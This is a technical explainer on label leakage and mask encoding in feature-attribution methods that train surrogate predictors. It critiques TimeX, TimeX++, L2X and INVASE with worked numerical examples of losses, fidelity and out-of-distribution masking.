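# Label leakage in explainers that train their own surrogate predictor

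## Why would an explainer train a second model?

An explainer is a method for finding out which parts of an input a trained machine-learning model relied on. People want explainers in fields such as medicine, finance and law, where they act on the output of neural networks too large for anyone to follow step by step. Some explainers probe the trained model directly, while others train a second model and derive the explanation from it. Label leakage can occur in the second kind when information about the correct answer reaches the second model, or the explanation, by a route the original model never used, which makes the explanation look better than it is.

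Liu, Wang and colleagues made this charge in *TIMEX++* (2024) against TimeX, an explainer for time series (measurements taken in sequence). Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues had presented TimeX in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (2023). The charge was "label leakage caused by re-optimizing a white-box predictive model". A small classifier is enough to explain these terms.

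### A classifier and its mask

Suppose a hospital has a neural network f that classifies heartbeat recordings as "normal" or "arrhythmia". Each recording X is a row of 100 voltage readings. The network takes all 100 and returns f(X), the probability of arrhythmia. It is the black box, meaning the trained model that someone wants to explain, and its parameters stay fixed throughout. The true label Y is the correct diagnosis, which f usually but not always predicts.

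A common form of explanation is a mask, which marks each reading as shown or hidden. For a recording that f classes as arrhythmia, the mask might show readings 40 to 52, the sharp spike in the middle of the beat, and hide the other 87. This mask amounts to a claim that those 13 readings were enough for f to class the recording as arrhythmia.

Finding a good mask by trying many on the same recording and watching the model's output is slow. When Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared methods of this sort on text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, they typically allowed each method 1,000 passes through the model for a single explanation. A selector is much faster. It is a network, trained once on many recordings, that takes the full recording and outputs a mask in one pass.

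Training a selector requires a score for its masks. The score usually depends on whether a predictor still outputs the right class when it is given only the parts of the input that the mask leaves visible. The obvious predictor to use is f itself.

### What f does with a mostly blank recording

f needs a number for each of its 100 inputs, even when some are removed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that depend on removing features from a model. They do so in many ways, including zeros, default values, blurring, samples from a generative model, and averages over plausible values. Zeros are the simplest, but a recording with 13 real readings and 87 zeros resembles nothing in f's training data. On such an out-of-distribution input, f's output may have little to do with the 13 readings.

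Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) show how bad this can get in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They tested a standard image network that had 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and the original network failed largely because the damaged images were unlike those it was trained on.

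The errors are also systematic. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and the same type of network classed the result as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts they removed. The network was apparently responding to the pattern of the masking, which can look like a crossword, rather than to the visible worm. Across many images, its outputs shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly found a brain tumour but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible.

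Sridhar and colleagues measure this drift by comparing how often the model picks each class on masked inputs and on whole ones. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. If f classes half of all whole recordings as arrhythmia but only a tenth of the masked ones, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With no drift it would be zero. A selector trained against such an f learns in part to choose masks based on how f responds to the blanks.

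There is some disagreement over why this matters. Hooker and colleagues argue that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was removed or because the input looked unfamiliar to the model. Hase and colleagues reply that for one particular trained model there are no separate causes to distinguish, since the input changed and the output changed with it. They object instead that the output may not reflect what the model learned, which is what people expect an explanation to show. If a model learned to judge the sentiment of single words, and the word is replaced with a special "mask" token that never occurred in training, the model will still return a number. That number depends on the random starting weights and on choices the designer made for other reasons, rather than on the training data. For a fixed black box, this seems the better argument because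 it does not require imagining a different model.

### Training a surrogate predictor

Several remedies leave f as the predictor. Some fill the gaps with more realistic values. Others depend on the architecture. A vision transformer, for example, processes an image as a set of patches, and Jain and colleagues found that dropping the hidden patches removed most of the bias. Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on masked inputs, which lowered their text classifiers' accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made them up to 22.9 points more robust to missing words. That helps a developer who has not yet built the model, but not a hospital that wants to understand the network it already uses, because retraining produces a different network.

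The remaining option is to leave f unchanged and train a second model, the surrogate predictor, to handle the blanks. Because it is trained on masked recordings, it can learn to treat a blank as a missing value instead of a voltage of zero. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes how L2X and INVASE, two explainers older than TimeX, train such a predictor together with the selector, which is called joint training. TimeX copies part of f and fine-tunes the copy on masked series. A more recent example, *InstaSHAP* (2025), uses a masked surrogate to remove features.

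The problem may not require a full second network. Sridhar and colleagues keep f frozen and fit only a linear correction to its outputs, which has six parameters when there are two classes. They train the correction so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches f's prediction on the full input. Across medical images, text and tables, this did as well as or better than more elaborate remedies in many comparisons, so at least some of the distortion can be corrected by adjusting f's outputs alone.

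The drawback of a larger surrogate is that the explanation now rests on a model other than f. Hase and colleagues raise this objection to evaluating explanations with a separately trained model, whose scores may not reflect whether an explanation is faithful to the model being explained. So one has to ask how closely the surrogate follows f, which is called its fidelity. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) gives the usual calculation, which is accuracy with the black box's outputs in place of the true labels.

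Say f is right on 90 of 100 test recordings. One surrogate copies f exactly, errors included, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 90%. Another diagnoses every recording correctly, so its accuracy is 100%, but its fidelity is 90% because it disagrees with f on the ten recordings f gets wrong. The accurate surrogate would be a better replacement for f but is a worse explanation of it. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) even calls a surrogate that generalises better than the black box an actively bad result, because it can hide the black box's limitations from people who will keep using it.

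### Two senses of "white-box"

That last title uses "white box" for a model that people can understand, but the term has a different meaning in the charge against TimeX. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) defines a black box as a model whose internals are either unknown to the observer, or known but not understandable by humans. "White box" can therefore mean either a model whose internals are known or one whose internals humans can understand.

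When "black box" means "not understandable", its opposite is an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a sum of simple curves, one for each feature. Some researchers would use such a model in place of the black box instead of explaining it. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a sum of curves fitted directly to the true labels had an AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.917 for the black box. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. When "black box" means "unknown", its opposite is an accessible model, which the explainer can copy, compute gradients through and update because it has the architecture and weights. A network with ten million weights can be fully accessible and still be impossible to understand.

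The mask is the readable part of the surrogate that Queen and colleagues call interpretable. The surrogate's main component starts as a copy of the black box's encoder (the part that turns a series into an internal vector), and a doctor could follow the copy no better than the original. Liu and colleagues use "white box" to mean that a model's architecture and parameters are accessible. They apply the term both to the original model, whose internals TimeX needs to copy, and to the copy, which TimeX then trains further. Label information can enter during this further training.

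### Three things a surrogate can match

What the surrogate learns depends on which of three targets it is trained to predict. The first is the true label Y. According to Covert and colleagues, INVASE trains its predictor this way, and the ideal result is p(Y | X_S = x_S), the probability of each diagnosis given only the visible readings x_S, where S is the set of positions shown.

The surrogate can instead match the black box's output f(X). Its ideal output is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], f's average output over all recordings with the same visible readings. If 200 recordings share readings 40 to 52 but differ elsewhere, and f returns 0.9 on half of them and 0.5 on the other half, a surrogate trained on f should output 0.7. If 120 of the 200 patients have an arrhythmia, a surrogate trained on Y should output 0.6. Covert and colleagues place L2X among the methods that match the model's output. Jethani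 and colleagues point out that the same training procedure can serve either purpose, depending on whether the labels come from the data or from a trained model.

Finally, a surrogate can learn to match f's internal representations. The encoder inside f turns each recording into a vector, and recordings that f treats as similar get nearby vectors. TimeX trains its surrogate to reproduce the distances between these vectors as well as f's outputs. In principle, this makes the surrogate resemble f more closely than matching outputs alone would, since two models can give the same outputs for quite different reasons.

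### Explaining the model or explaining the task

The surrogate's training target determines whether the explanation is about the model or the task. Suppose the hospital recorded most of its arrhythmia patients on an old machine that slightly raises the first five readings, and f learned to rely on the raised readings. A correct explanation of the model shows readings 1 to 5, while a correct explanation of the task, meaning what separates arrhythmia from a normal beat in real patients, shows the spike at readings 40 to 52. A surrogate trained on Y with masks that show the spike may predict very well, and a cardiologist would find the result reassuring even though f still relies on the raised readings.

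Liu and colleagues state that they want to explain the model, so the visible part of the series should be enough to produce the model's output, whatever the true label is. Explaining the task is also a legitimate aim. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give an example of each in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. A rejected loan applicant needs to know which features the bank's model responded to, because only changes to those features will alter the decision. A cancer biologist looking for genes that affect drug response is not interested in one particular model and wants every informative gene to get credit.

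A surrogate trained to match f(X) can find a feature informative that f never uses, even if it has learned its target perfectly. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then computed feature importance in two ways. When they filled in the missing features independently of the known ones, body mass index got no credit, which is correct for this model. When they averaged the model's output over people who shared the known features, body mass index got credit because it correlates with features that the model uses. A well-trained surrogate approximates this same average, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Filling in features independently avoids this problem, but it also creates impossible patients, which are the kind of out-of-distribution inputs that the surrogate was supposed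 to eliminate. For correlated features, there seems to be no way to avoid both problems.

### What label leakage means here

"Leakage" has two more familiar meanings in machine learning. In model building, it means that information from the test data, or from the answer itself, got into training and inflated the measured accuracy. In privacy research, it means that a model's outputs or explanations reveal something about the people in its training data.

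Label leakage in an explainer is a fault in how the surrogate predicts the class, and it can occur even when the black box is sound and the patients' data are safe. Nothing has leaked if the surrogate predicts "arrhythmia" from the raised readings that f also used. But if it learned from training on Y to predict the class from the spike, which f did not use, then it has label information that f's prediction did not rely on, and its success is not evidence about f.

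The mask can also reveal the label, because the selector has access to the whole recording and can signal the class to the surrogate through its choice of which readings to show, whatever their values. This is called encoding, and *Don't be fooled* (2023) describes it as a label hidden in the locations of the removed features. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) notes that masked inputs fall outside the original classifier's training distribution, but that training a new model on them makes encoding possible, most often when the selector and predictor are trained jointly.

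## How does TimeX train its surrogate, and what is it accused of?

TimeX trains its selector and surrogate together, the arrangement most open to encoding. Whether the true label can also leak in depends on what the loss, the number that training tries to minimize, compares the surrogate's output with.

Queen and colleagues treat the black box as two parts. An encoder G turns a series x into a vector z = G(x), and a predictor F turns that vector into class probabilities, so that f(x) = F(G(x)). A series has T time steps and d sensors, and each sensor's value at each time step counts as one feature. The hospital's heartbeat recording has 100 features. One of the datasets used to test TimeX records people's daily activities with 17 sensors over 600 time steps, which gives 10,200 features per series.

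### From recording to masked recording

The selector, written Hᴱ, is a transformer that reads the full series and outputs a probability p of showing each feature. These probabilities are the explanation the user sees. During training, TimeX draws a binary mask M from them with one weighted coin toss per feature. If the selector outputs 0.9 for reading 45, the mask shows that reading in about nine draws out of ten.

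The mask is binary (shown or hidden), so a tiny change in p usually leaves it unchanged and gives no useful gradient for training the selector. TimeX therefore uses a straight-through estimator. The surrogate receives the binary mask, but the gradient calculation replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth function. Training can then adjust the selector based on the surrogate's errors.

A soft mask, which multiplies each reading by a number between 0 and 1, would be easier to train, but Queen and colleagues reject it because it only moves readings towards a baseline value. That can change the shape of the series. It can also leave the predictive pattern intact even when the mask ranks the readings in the wrong order. Suppose reading 45 determines the class by being the largest in the series, with a value of 10, and reading 70 has a value of 2. Mask weights of 0.4 and 0.6 turn these into 4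 and 1.2. Reading 45 is still the largest, so a surrogate can still find the class, even though the mask ranks reading 70 as more important. A binary mask removes hidden values completely, but its choice of positions might still reveal information about the class.

TimeX hides features in one of two ways. Where the architecture allows, it multiplies the surrogate's attention weights by the mask, so that hidden time steps contribute nothing. Otherwise it replaces the hidden values with noise:

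x_m = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ b

Here ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature, and each feature's value in b is drawn at random from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and variance in the dataset. If the mask shows readings 40 to 52, those 13 voltages stay the same and the other 87 are replaced with random ones. Each random voltage is plausible on its own, but together they make a jagged line that a heart would not produce.

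A masked series filled with noise can be even less typical of the original data than one filled with zeros. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which extends the TimeX++ paper, estimated how likely masked series were under the distribution of the original data. On all four of its synthetic datasets, noise-filled series had a lower estimated likelihood than zero-filled ones, although a different measure, of distance, put the noise-filled series closer to the originals. Noise alone therefore does not reliably make masked inputs safe for f.

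### A copy of the encoder

Queen and colleagues copy G's weights into a second encoder, Gᴱ, and continue training the copy on masked series. They do not pass masked series to G itself while training the explainer. A new predictor, Fᴱ, turns Gᴱ's vectors into class probabilities, and Gᴱ and Fᴱ together make up the surrogate.

| Part | Input and output | During TimeX's training |
|---|---|---|
| G, the black box's encoder | full series to vector z | frozen |
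| F, the black box's predictor | z to class probabilities | frozen |
| Hᴱ, the selector | full series to mask probabilities | updated |
| Gᴱ, which starts as a copy of G | masked series to vector zᴱ | updated |
| Fᴱ, a new predictor | zᴱ to class probabilities | updated |

TimeX also learns "landmarks", typical explanations that let users compare one recording with another. It chooses the starting landmarks by sampling from each class in the training set, which is apparently the only step in the published method that uses the dataset's classes. This sampling cannot affect the masks, because TimeX blocks gradients from the landmarks to the explanations.

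After training, f still makes the diagnoses, and the selector produces each explanation in one pass. The surrogate is not used for either and affects the explanations only through how it shaped the selector. A doctor looking at the mask therefore cannot directly see whether the surrogate learned to recognise heartbeats or masks.

### The four losses

Two of TimeX's losses shape the mask and two tie the surrogate to the black box. The sparsity loss compares each probability p with a target r that the user chooses:

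L_m = Σ ( p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)) )

The loss sums a Kullback–Leibler divergence over all features. Each term compares the selector's probability p of showing a feature with a fixed probability r. Queen and colleagues set r to 0.5 throughout their experiments. A feature with p = 0.5 then adds nothing to the loss, one with p = 0.9 or 0.1 adds 0.37, and one that the selector always shows or always hides adds 0.69. At this setting the loss favours undecided masks, although its purpose is to favour small ones, and every firm decision has to be offset by a gain elsewhere in the training objective. A lower r does push towards sparsity. With r = 0.1, always showing a feature adds 2.30 and always hiding it adds only 0.11.

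The connectedness loss is the average jump in probability from one time step to the next:

L_con = (1/(T × d)) Σ |p_t − p_{t+1}|

A mask that shows readings 40 to 52 with certainty and hides the rest has two jumps of size 1, so L_con is 2/100, or 0.02. A mask that shows thirteen isolated readings scattered through the middle of the recording would have 26 jumps and a loss of 0.26. The selector therefore tends to show continuous stretches, which are also easier for people to read.

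Model behaviour consistency is the loss that Queen and colleagues present as their main contribution. It asks whether the surrogate arranges masked recordings in the same way that the black box arranges whole ones:

L_MBC = (1/N²) Σ ( D(z_i, z_j) − D(zᴱ_i, zᴱ_j) )²

N is the number of recordings in a training batch, and the sum covers all N² pairs i and j. For D, Queen and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If two recordings have a similarity of 0.9 in G's space and their masked versions have a similarity of 0.7 in the copy's space, the pair adds 0.04 to the sum. The loss does not require zᴱ_i to equal z_i, since rotating every vector in the copy's space by the same angle would leave L_MBC unchanged.

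The label consistency loss does the same with class probabilities:

L_LC = Σ ( JS(F(z_i), F(z_j)) − JS(Fᴱ(zᴱ_i), Fᴱ(zᴱ_j)) )²

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that is zero when two distributions are equal. The first JS term measures how differently the black box classifies recordings i and j, and the other measures how differently the surrogate classifies their masked versions. TimeX minimises a weighted total:

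L = L_MBC + λ_LC L_LC + λ_E (L_m + λ_con L_con)

The weights λ set how much each part counts. Both consistency losses seem necessary, since the masks matched the ground-truth explanation much less closely on heartbeat data when Queen and colleagues removed either one.

### The wording of the charge

In their account of an occlusion experiment, Liu and colleagues charge that "re-optimizing" a white-box model causes label leakage. They hid the features that each explainer ranked lowest and measured how well the classifier f still performed. TimeX++ had narrower error bars than TimeX, which they attribute to the absence of label leakage in TimeX++. Zheng and colleagues repeat the claim almost word for word.

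Narrow error bars are weak evidence for this. Leakage could make results less stable if each training run produced a different arbitrary code between selector and surrogate. But training TimeX's extra network could also add variation without any leakage, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

Liu and colleagues make the fuller argument earlier in the TimeX++ paper, where they list two drawbacks of TimeX. One is that it needs the black box's architecture and weights, which users often do not have. This is correct, since TimeX copies G and needs G's vectors to compute L_MBC, but it limits where the method can be used and has nothing to do with leakage.

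The other drawback is what they call signalling and this reference calls encoding. They describe a cross-entropy loss between the surrogate's output and Y, which they call "the ground-truth label". Cross-entropy is the usual loss for training a classifier, and is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability. They argue that such a loss lets the masked series signal the value of Y and the surrogate learn to detect the signal. In a small example they constructed, an explainer indicates the class by showing either a high or a low value.

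Their descriptions of TimeX are inconsistent. A few sentences before the passage about Y, they write that TimeX fine-tunes its copy with a consistency loss between f's output on the full series and the copy's output on the masked one. Their introduction places TimeX among methods that apply f itself to the masked series, which in their view resolves signalling. But TimeX was designed to avoid applying f to masked series, as they acknowledge later when describing its retrained copy.

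### The published loss does not contain Y

None of the four losses that Queen and colleagues published uses the true label. L_m and L_con depend only on the mask probabilities. L_MBC compares vectors from the two encoders, and L_LC compares the outputs of the two predictors. When f misdiagnoses a patient, these losses still train the surrogate to match f on that patient rather than the correct diagnosis.

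The label loss as printed, L_LC, is even further from a comparison with Y, because it only compares how much f's outputs differ between recordings with how much the surrogate's outputs differ between them. For example, f might give a patient with an arrhythmia probabilities of 0.9 for arrhythmia and 0.1 for normal, and a healthy patient 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence between these two outputs is about 0.275. A surrogate with the classes swapped would give 0.1 and 0.9 for the first patient and 0.8 and 0.2 for the second. The divergence between its outputs is also about 0.275, so L_LC is zero.

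| Loss, averaged over the two patients | Surrogate identical to f | Surrogate with classes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| TimeX's printed label loss | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from f on each recording | 0 | 0.28 |
| Cross-entropy with the true label | 0.16 | 1.96 |

The same holds for any number of classes. Permuting the surrogate's classes leaves every divergence between its own outputs unchanged, and L_MBC does not involve classes. A surrogate could therefore reach the lowest possible loss with zero fidelity. Queen and colleagues surely did not intend this. The printed formula is weaker than their definition of model behaviour consistency, which requires the two predictors to give similar outputs for every sample, and weaker than their description of Fᴱ as trained to agree with F.

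Liu and colleagues write that TimeX++ uses the same Jensen–Shannon divergence as TimeX for its label loss. The losses still differ, because the TimeX++ loss compares f's output on a full series with f's output on an altered version of that same series. Applying a loss of that form to the swapped surrogate gives the 0.28 in the table.

The public code could show which loss TimeX uses. Queen and colleagues released theirs with the consistency loss in loss_cl.py and the model in bc_model.py. Liu and colleagues built their experiments on that code and reproduce the TimeX baseline by setting is_timex to true. Neither repository's description of the method specifies whether training uses Y. Research code sometimes includes terms that the paper leaves out, and an additional cross-entropy term would fix the order of the classes, which the printed loss leaves open. If the code includes such a term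 and it uses Y, this part of the accusation would be correct for the code but not for the method described in the paper.

Loose notation may also explain the mismatch. In the TimeX++ paper, the general objective measures consistency with Y, "the original label", but Liu and colleagues then minimise a version with f(X) in place of Y. Zheng and colleagues define Y as the class that f predicts, at least when they introduce the classifier. Their derivation of the new objective lists three problems to solve, none of which is a loss against the true label. If Y meant f's prediction throughout, the complaint about signalling would fit TimeX much better, though the words "ground-truth label" would still be wrong.

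### Joint training remains

Even without Y, the way TimeX trains gives the accusation some basis. The selector reads the whole recording, so it has the information needed to work out what f will predict. The surrogate receives the masked recording and has to reproduce relations between f's outputs. Both networks are trained to reduce the same total loss, and the straight-through estimator carries gradients from the surrogate's errors back to the selector. This arrangement doesn't require the visible readings to be the ones f used, so the two networks can learn a code in which the choice of visible positions conveys f's prediction.

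Label leakage would be harder with f as the predictor, because f's weights are fixed and it cannot learn a new code. A selector can still exploit f's odd responses to masked inputs. Retraining the predictor removes the protection of fixed weights, so this part of the objection to "re-optimizing" it is sound. Liu and colleagues also make the more general criticism that consistency in the surrogate's behaviour "may not equal consistency in explanation". This criticism does not depend on where the labels come from.

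The pairwise losses don't prevent a code of this kind. The code only has to indicate which recordings f treats alike, without naming their classes, and both consistency losses reward that information. L_MBC is harder to satisfy because the surrogate must match graded similarities as well as class differences. But a mask over 100 readings has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, enough to encode those finer distinctions too.

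Queen and colleagues deliberately kept the connection between the two encoders loose. They did not force each zᴱ to match z, because this would stop the copy from learning important features of explanations that are absent from the black box's own space. That freedom may be useful for summarising explanations, but it is a risk for faithfulness, because f could not have used information that its encoder does not represent.

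The sparsity loss L_m restricts the mask somewhat, because its average over recordings is an upper limit on how much information a sampled mask can carry about the series. But with r = 0.5, a selector could still encode a two-class prediction by always showing reading 1 for arrhythmia and always hiding it for normal beats, while leaving the other 99 readings at p = 0.5. This adds only 0.69 to L_m. A mask that gives the real explanation, always showing readings 40 to 52 and always hiding the other 87, adds about 69, so L_m alone penalizes it a hundred times as much.

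On the other hand, a selector that leaves most readings at 0.5 shows the surrogate about half of every recording. That may be enough for the surrogate to detect an arrhythmia from the voltages, and then a code would help the selector little. The published losses allow encoding but don't make it inevitable, and experiments are needed to find out whether it occurs in a trained TimeX model.

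## How can a mask tell the surrogate the answer?

The clearest cases of encoding come from L2X and INVASE. Both train a selector and a surrogate together, as TimeX does. But their objective is simple enough for researchers to prove which masks score best, and some of those masks are nearly useless as explanations.

### The objective that L2X and INVASE share

In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) designed L2X to show, for each input, the k features that carry the most information about the black box's output, where the user chooses k. They measure this information as mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between the visible features and a fair coin toss is 1 bit if the features always reveal the result and zero if they are unrelated to it.

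Calculating the mutual information exactly would require the probability of each class given every possible set of visible readings. If 13 of 100 readings are visible, there are about 7 × 10¹⁵ such sets. L2X instead trains a single surrogate to estimate the probabilities for any set. L2X replaces the hidden readings with zeros and scores the surrogate by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the black box's class. Apart from a constant, the average score is a lower bound on the mutual information, so L2X trains both networks to raise it.

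*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number of visible features vary between inputs. It selects each feature separately, with a fixed penalty for each one shown. A third network, the baseline, makes training steadier but does not change which selector and surrogate score best.

Jethani and colleagues write both methods as one problem, which is to maximise the average of

log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ R(s)

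Here x is the input, s is the mask the selector draws given x, and m(x, s) is the masked input. The surrogate assigns probability q to the target class y. The penalty R(s) grows with the number of visible features, and λ sets its weight. L2X replaces the penalty with the limit k. The proofs apply whether y is the black box's output, as in L2X, or the true label, as in INVASE.

*Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) derives the L2X objective differently, as a lower bound on the likelihood of classes drawn from the black box. Under either derivation, a selector and surrogate score well if the surrogate gives the right class a high probability and the mask is small. The score is the same whether the surrogate used the visible values or the choice of positions.

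### How a code forms

A code can emerge during training without anyone designing it. Suppose half of the hospital's recordings are arrhythmias, and early in training the selector happens to show reading 1 in 60% of arrhythmias and 40% of normal beats. If the other readings carried no information about the label, the surrogate's best prediction would be a 0.6 probability of arrhythmia when reading 1 is visible and 0.4 when it is hidden, whatever the voltage.

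That response changes which choices raise the selector's score. On an arrhythmia, showing reading 1 now raises the score by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, minus the penalty λ. On a normal beat, hiding it raises the score by 0.41 and also avoids the penalty. If λ is below 0.41, training pushes the selector to show reading 1 more often on arrhythmias and hide it more often on normal beats. The surrogate then becomes more confident, which makes the next push larger. Eventually, the selector can show reading 1 for every arrhythmia and hide it for every normal beat. A doctor would then see reading 1 marked as the reason for the diagnosis, although its voltage had no influence on anything.

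Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020) described this failure in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, before Jethani and colleagues published their proofs. They call it the "combinatorial shortcuts problem" and list L2X among the methods that may suffer from it. In their example, the selector hides the first half of the features for positive cases and the second half for negative ones. The surrogate can then use the position of the blank half to predict the class. A mask can therefore encode the class even when it leaves half of the features visible.

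### What the choice of features adds

A surrogate that trains alongside a selector has two sources of information. It sees the visible values, and it sees that this particular selector chose to show them. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, base a definition on this distinction. A selector has no label leakage, in their sense, if

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

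for every selection that can occur. The left side is the probability of the label given the visible values x_S alone, and the right side adds the fact that the selector chose the set S. Their definition covers only leakage through the mask, which is encoding.

They illustrate it with two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label that is their sum:

| x₁ | x₂ | Label | What the surrogate sees |
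|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | x₁ = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x₂ = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x₂ = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

If x₁ had been chosen by coin toss and its value was 1, the label could be 1 or 2 with equal probability, because the hidden x₂ could be 0 or 1. But this selector shows x₁ only when both features are 1, so a surrogate trained with it can predict 2 with certainty. The surrogate predicts all four cases correctly from an average of 0.75 features, whereas a mask that didn't leak the label would have to show both. It could also infer every hidden value, which Oosterhuis and colleagues call feature leakage.

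A selector provably avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of showing a set of features depends only on the values of the features in that set. The selectors of L2X and INVASE read every feature before choosing, so their design doesn't guarantee that they meet this condition.

The condition is so strict that even a selector that always shows the highest voltage in a recording violates it, because the choice reveals that every hidden voltage is lower. This leak seems harmless, and a doctor would probably expect it. A mask whose positions encode the diagnosis is much worse. The definition establishes whether the choice of features carries extra information, but not whether that information makes the explanation misleading.

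It also shows where L2X departs from its original justification. Covert and colleagues point out that the mutual information interpretation holds only if the surrogate's output equals the probability of the class given the visible values, which is the left side of the equation. Joint training pushes the surrogate towards the right side, because the right side is the better prediction. More data or a larger network would not correct this, because encoding is a good solution to the objective L2X optimises.

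### One visible feature can be enough

Jethani and colleagues prove that the best-scoring selector shows at most one feature per input if the full input X determines the class Y, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty rises with every visible feature.

The proof uses a code in which feature 1 stands for class 1, feature 2 for class 2, and so on. The selector reads the whole input, computes its class c, and shows only feature c. The surrogate learns to give class c a probability of 1 when only feature c is visible, whatever that feature's value. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the highest value a log-probability can take, no other pair of networks can predict better. Any pair that shows more features has a larger penalty and predicts no better, so it scores lower.

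The position of a single visible pixel can encode which digit an image shows. A 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 possible positions, so the choice of position can carry log₂ 784, or about 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Ordinary training can find such a code, since Jethani and colleagues got 96% accuracy on such digits from L2X with one visible pixel.

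In general, if a mask may show up to n of D features, the number of possible masks is

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, n)

where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of D. The logarithm of this sum to base 2 gives the capacity in bits. It grows quickly, and allowing a second pixel in the digit image raises the capacity from 9.6 to 18.2 bits.

A mask that shows any 13 of the heartbeat recording's 100 readings can carry almost 53 bits. If the 13 readings must be consecutive, there are only 88 possible masks, which can carry about 6.5 bits. A diagnosis of normal or arrhythmia takes only one bit, so a preference for continuous stretches, such as TimeX's connectedness loss, leaves ample capacity for the mask to encode the diagnosis.

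The surrogate must also be able to recognise which features are hidden. Jethani and colleagues assume that hidden features are replaced with a special symbol that never occurs in the data. Zeros work almost as well for voltages, because a real reading is rarely exactly zero. They work less well for images with many black pixels, where a visible black pixel looks the same as a hidden one. TimeX's noise makes hidden features harder to recognise, but the surrogate can still learn to tell jagged noise from a smooth heartbeat. Blocking attention makes them easy to recognise, because the mask then acts directly inside the surrogate.

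### When the label is uncertain

The diagnosis often remains uncertain even with a full real recording, so the best possible prediction is a probability such as 37%. Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to this case by letting each mask stand for a set of class probabilities. The selector computes the probabilities from the full input and outputs the mask that stands for them, and the surrogate converts the mask back into those probabilities.

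The heartbeat recording has 100 readings, so there are 101 masks with at most one visible reading, including the blank mask. That gives one mask for each whole percentage from 0 to 100. The blank mask can mean a 0% chance of arrhythmia, reading 37 on its own can mean 37%, and so on. With up to two visible readings there are 5,051 masks, enough for steps of 0.02 percentage points.

This extension proves that such a pair of networks exists, but the pair may not always get the best score, because rounding the probabilities loses some accuracy. The loss is usually tiny. If the true probability is 50.5% and the surrogate returns 50%, the average log-probability falls by only 0.00005. A mask that shows 13 readings without encoding the answer would be penalized for 12 more readings than the code, so for a recording like this it would score better only if λ were below about 0.000004. Jethani and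 colleagues tried values of λ from 0.05 to 0.25 in their tests of INVASE on synthetic data.

### Signalling with ten values

Liu and colleagues support their charge against TimeX with an example in which the signal is the visible value instead of its position. The series has ten values, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y is 1 if the fourth value is positive and 0 if it is negative. The right explanation is the fourth value, since it alone determines Y.

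The selector in the example does something else. When Y is 0, it shows a largest value in the series, and when Y is 1, it shows a smallest one. Suppose the series is

+1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, −1

The fourth value is −1, so Y is 0 and the selector shows one of the +1s. A surrogate trained on such masks learns to predict 0 from a +1 and 1 from a −1. This reverses the rule connecting the fourth value with Y, so the mask is misleading as well as uninformative.

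The surrogate makes a mistake only when all ten values are equal. If they are all −1, then Y is 0, but the largest value is also −1 and the surrogate predicts 1. If they are all +1, then Y is 1 and the surrogate predicts 0. The chance that the other nine values all match the fourth is 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512, so the surrogate is right 511 times in 512. The mask can show the fourth value only in the series where all ten values are equal. In every other series, it shows a value opposite to the fourth, which must come from a different position.

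The true classifier does far worse with the same masks. Suppose f checks whether the fourth value is positive, and zeros replace the hidden values. The fourth input is then almost always zero, so f outputs 0, which is right about half the time. Evaluating these masks with the surrogate would make them look nearly perfect, even though f does no better than guessing with them.

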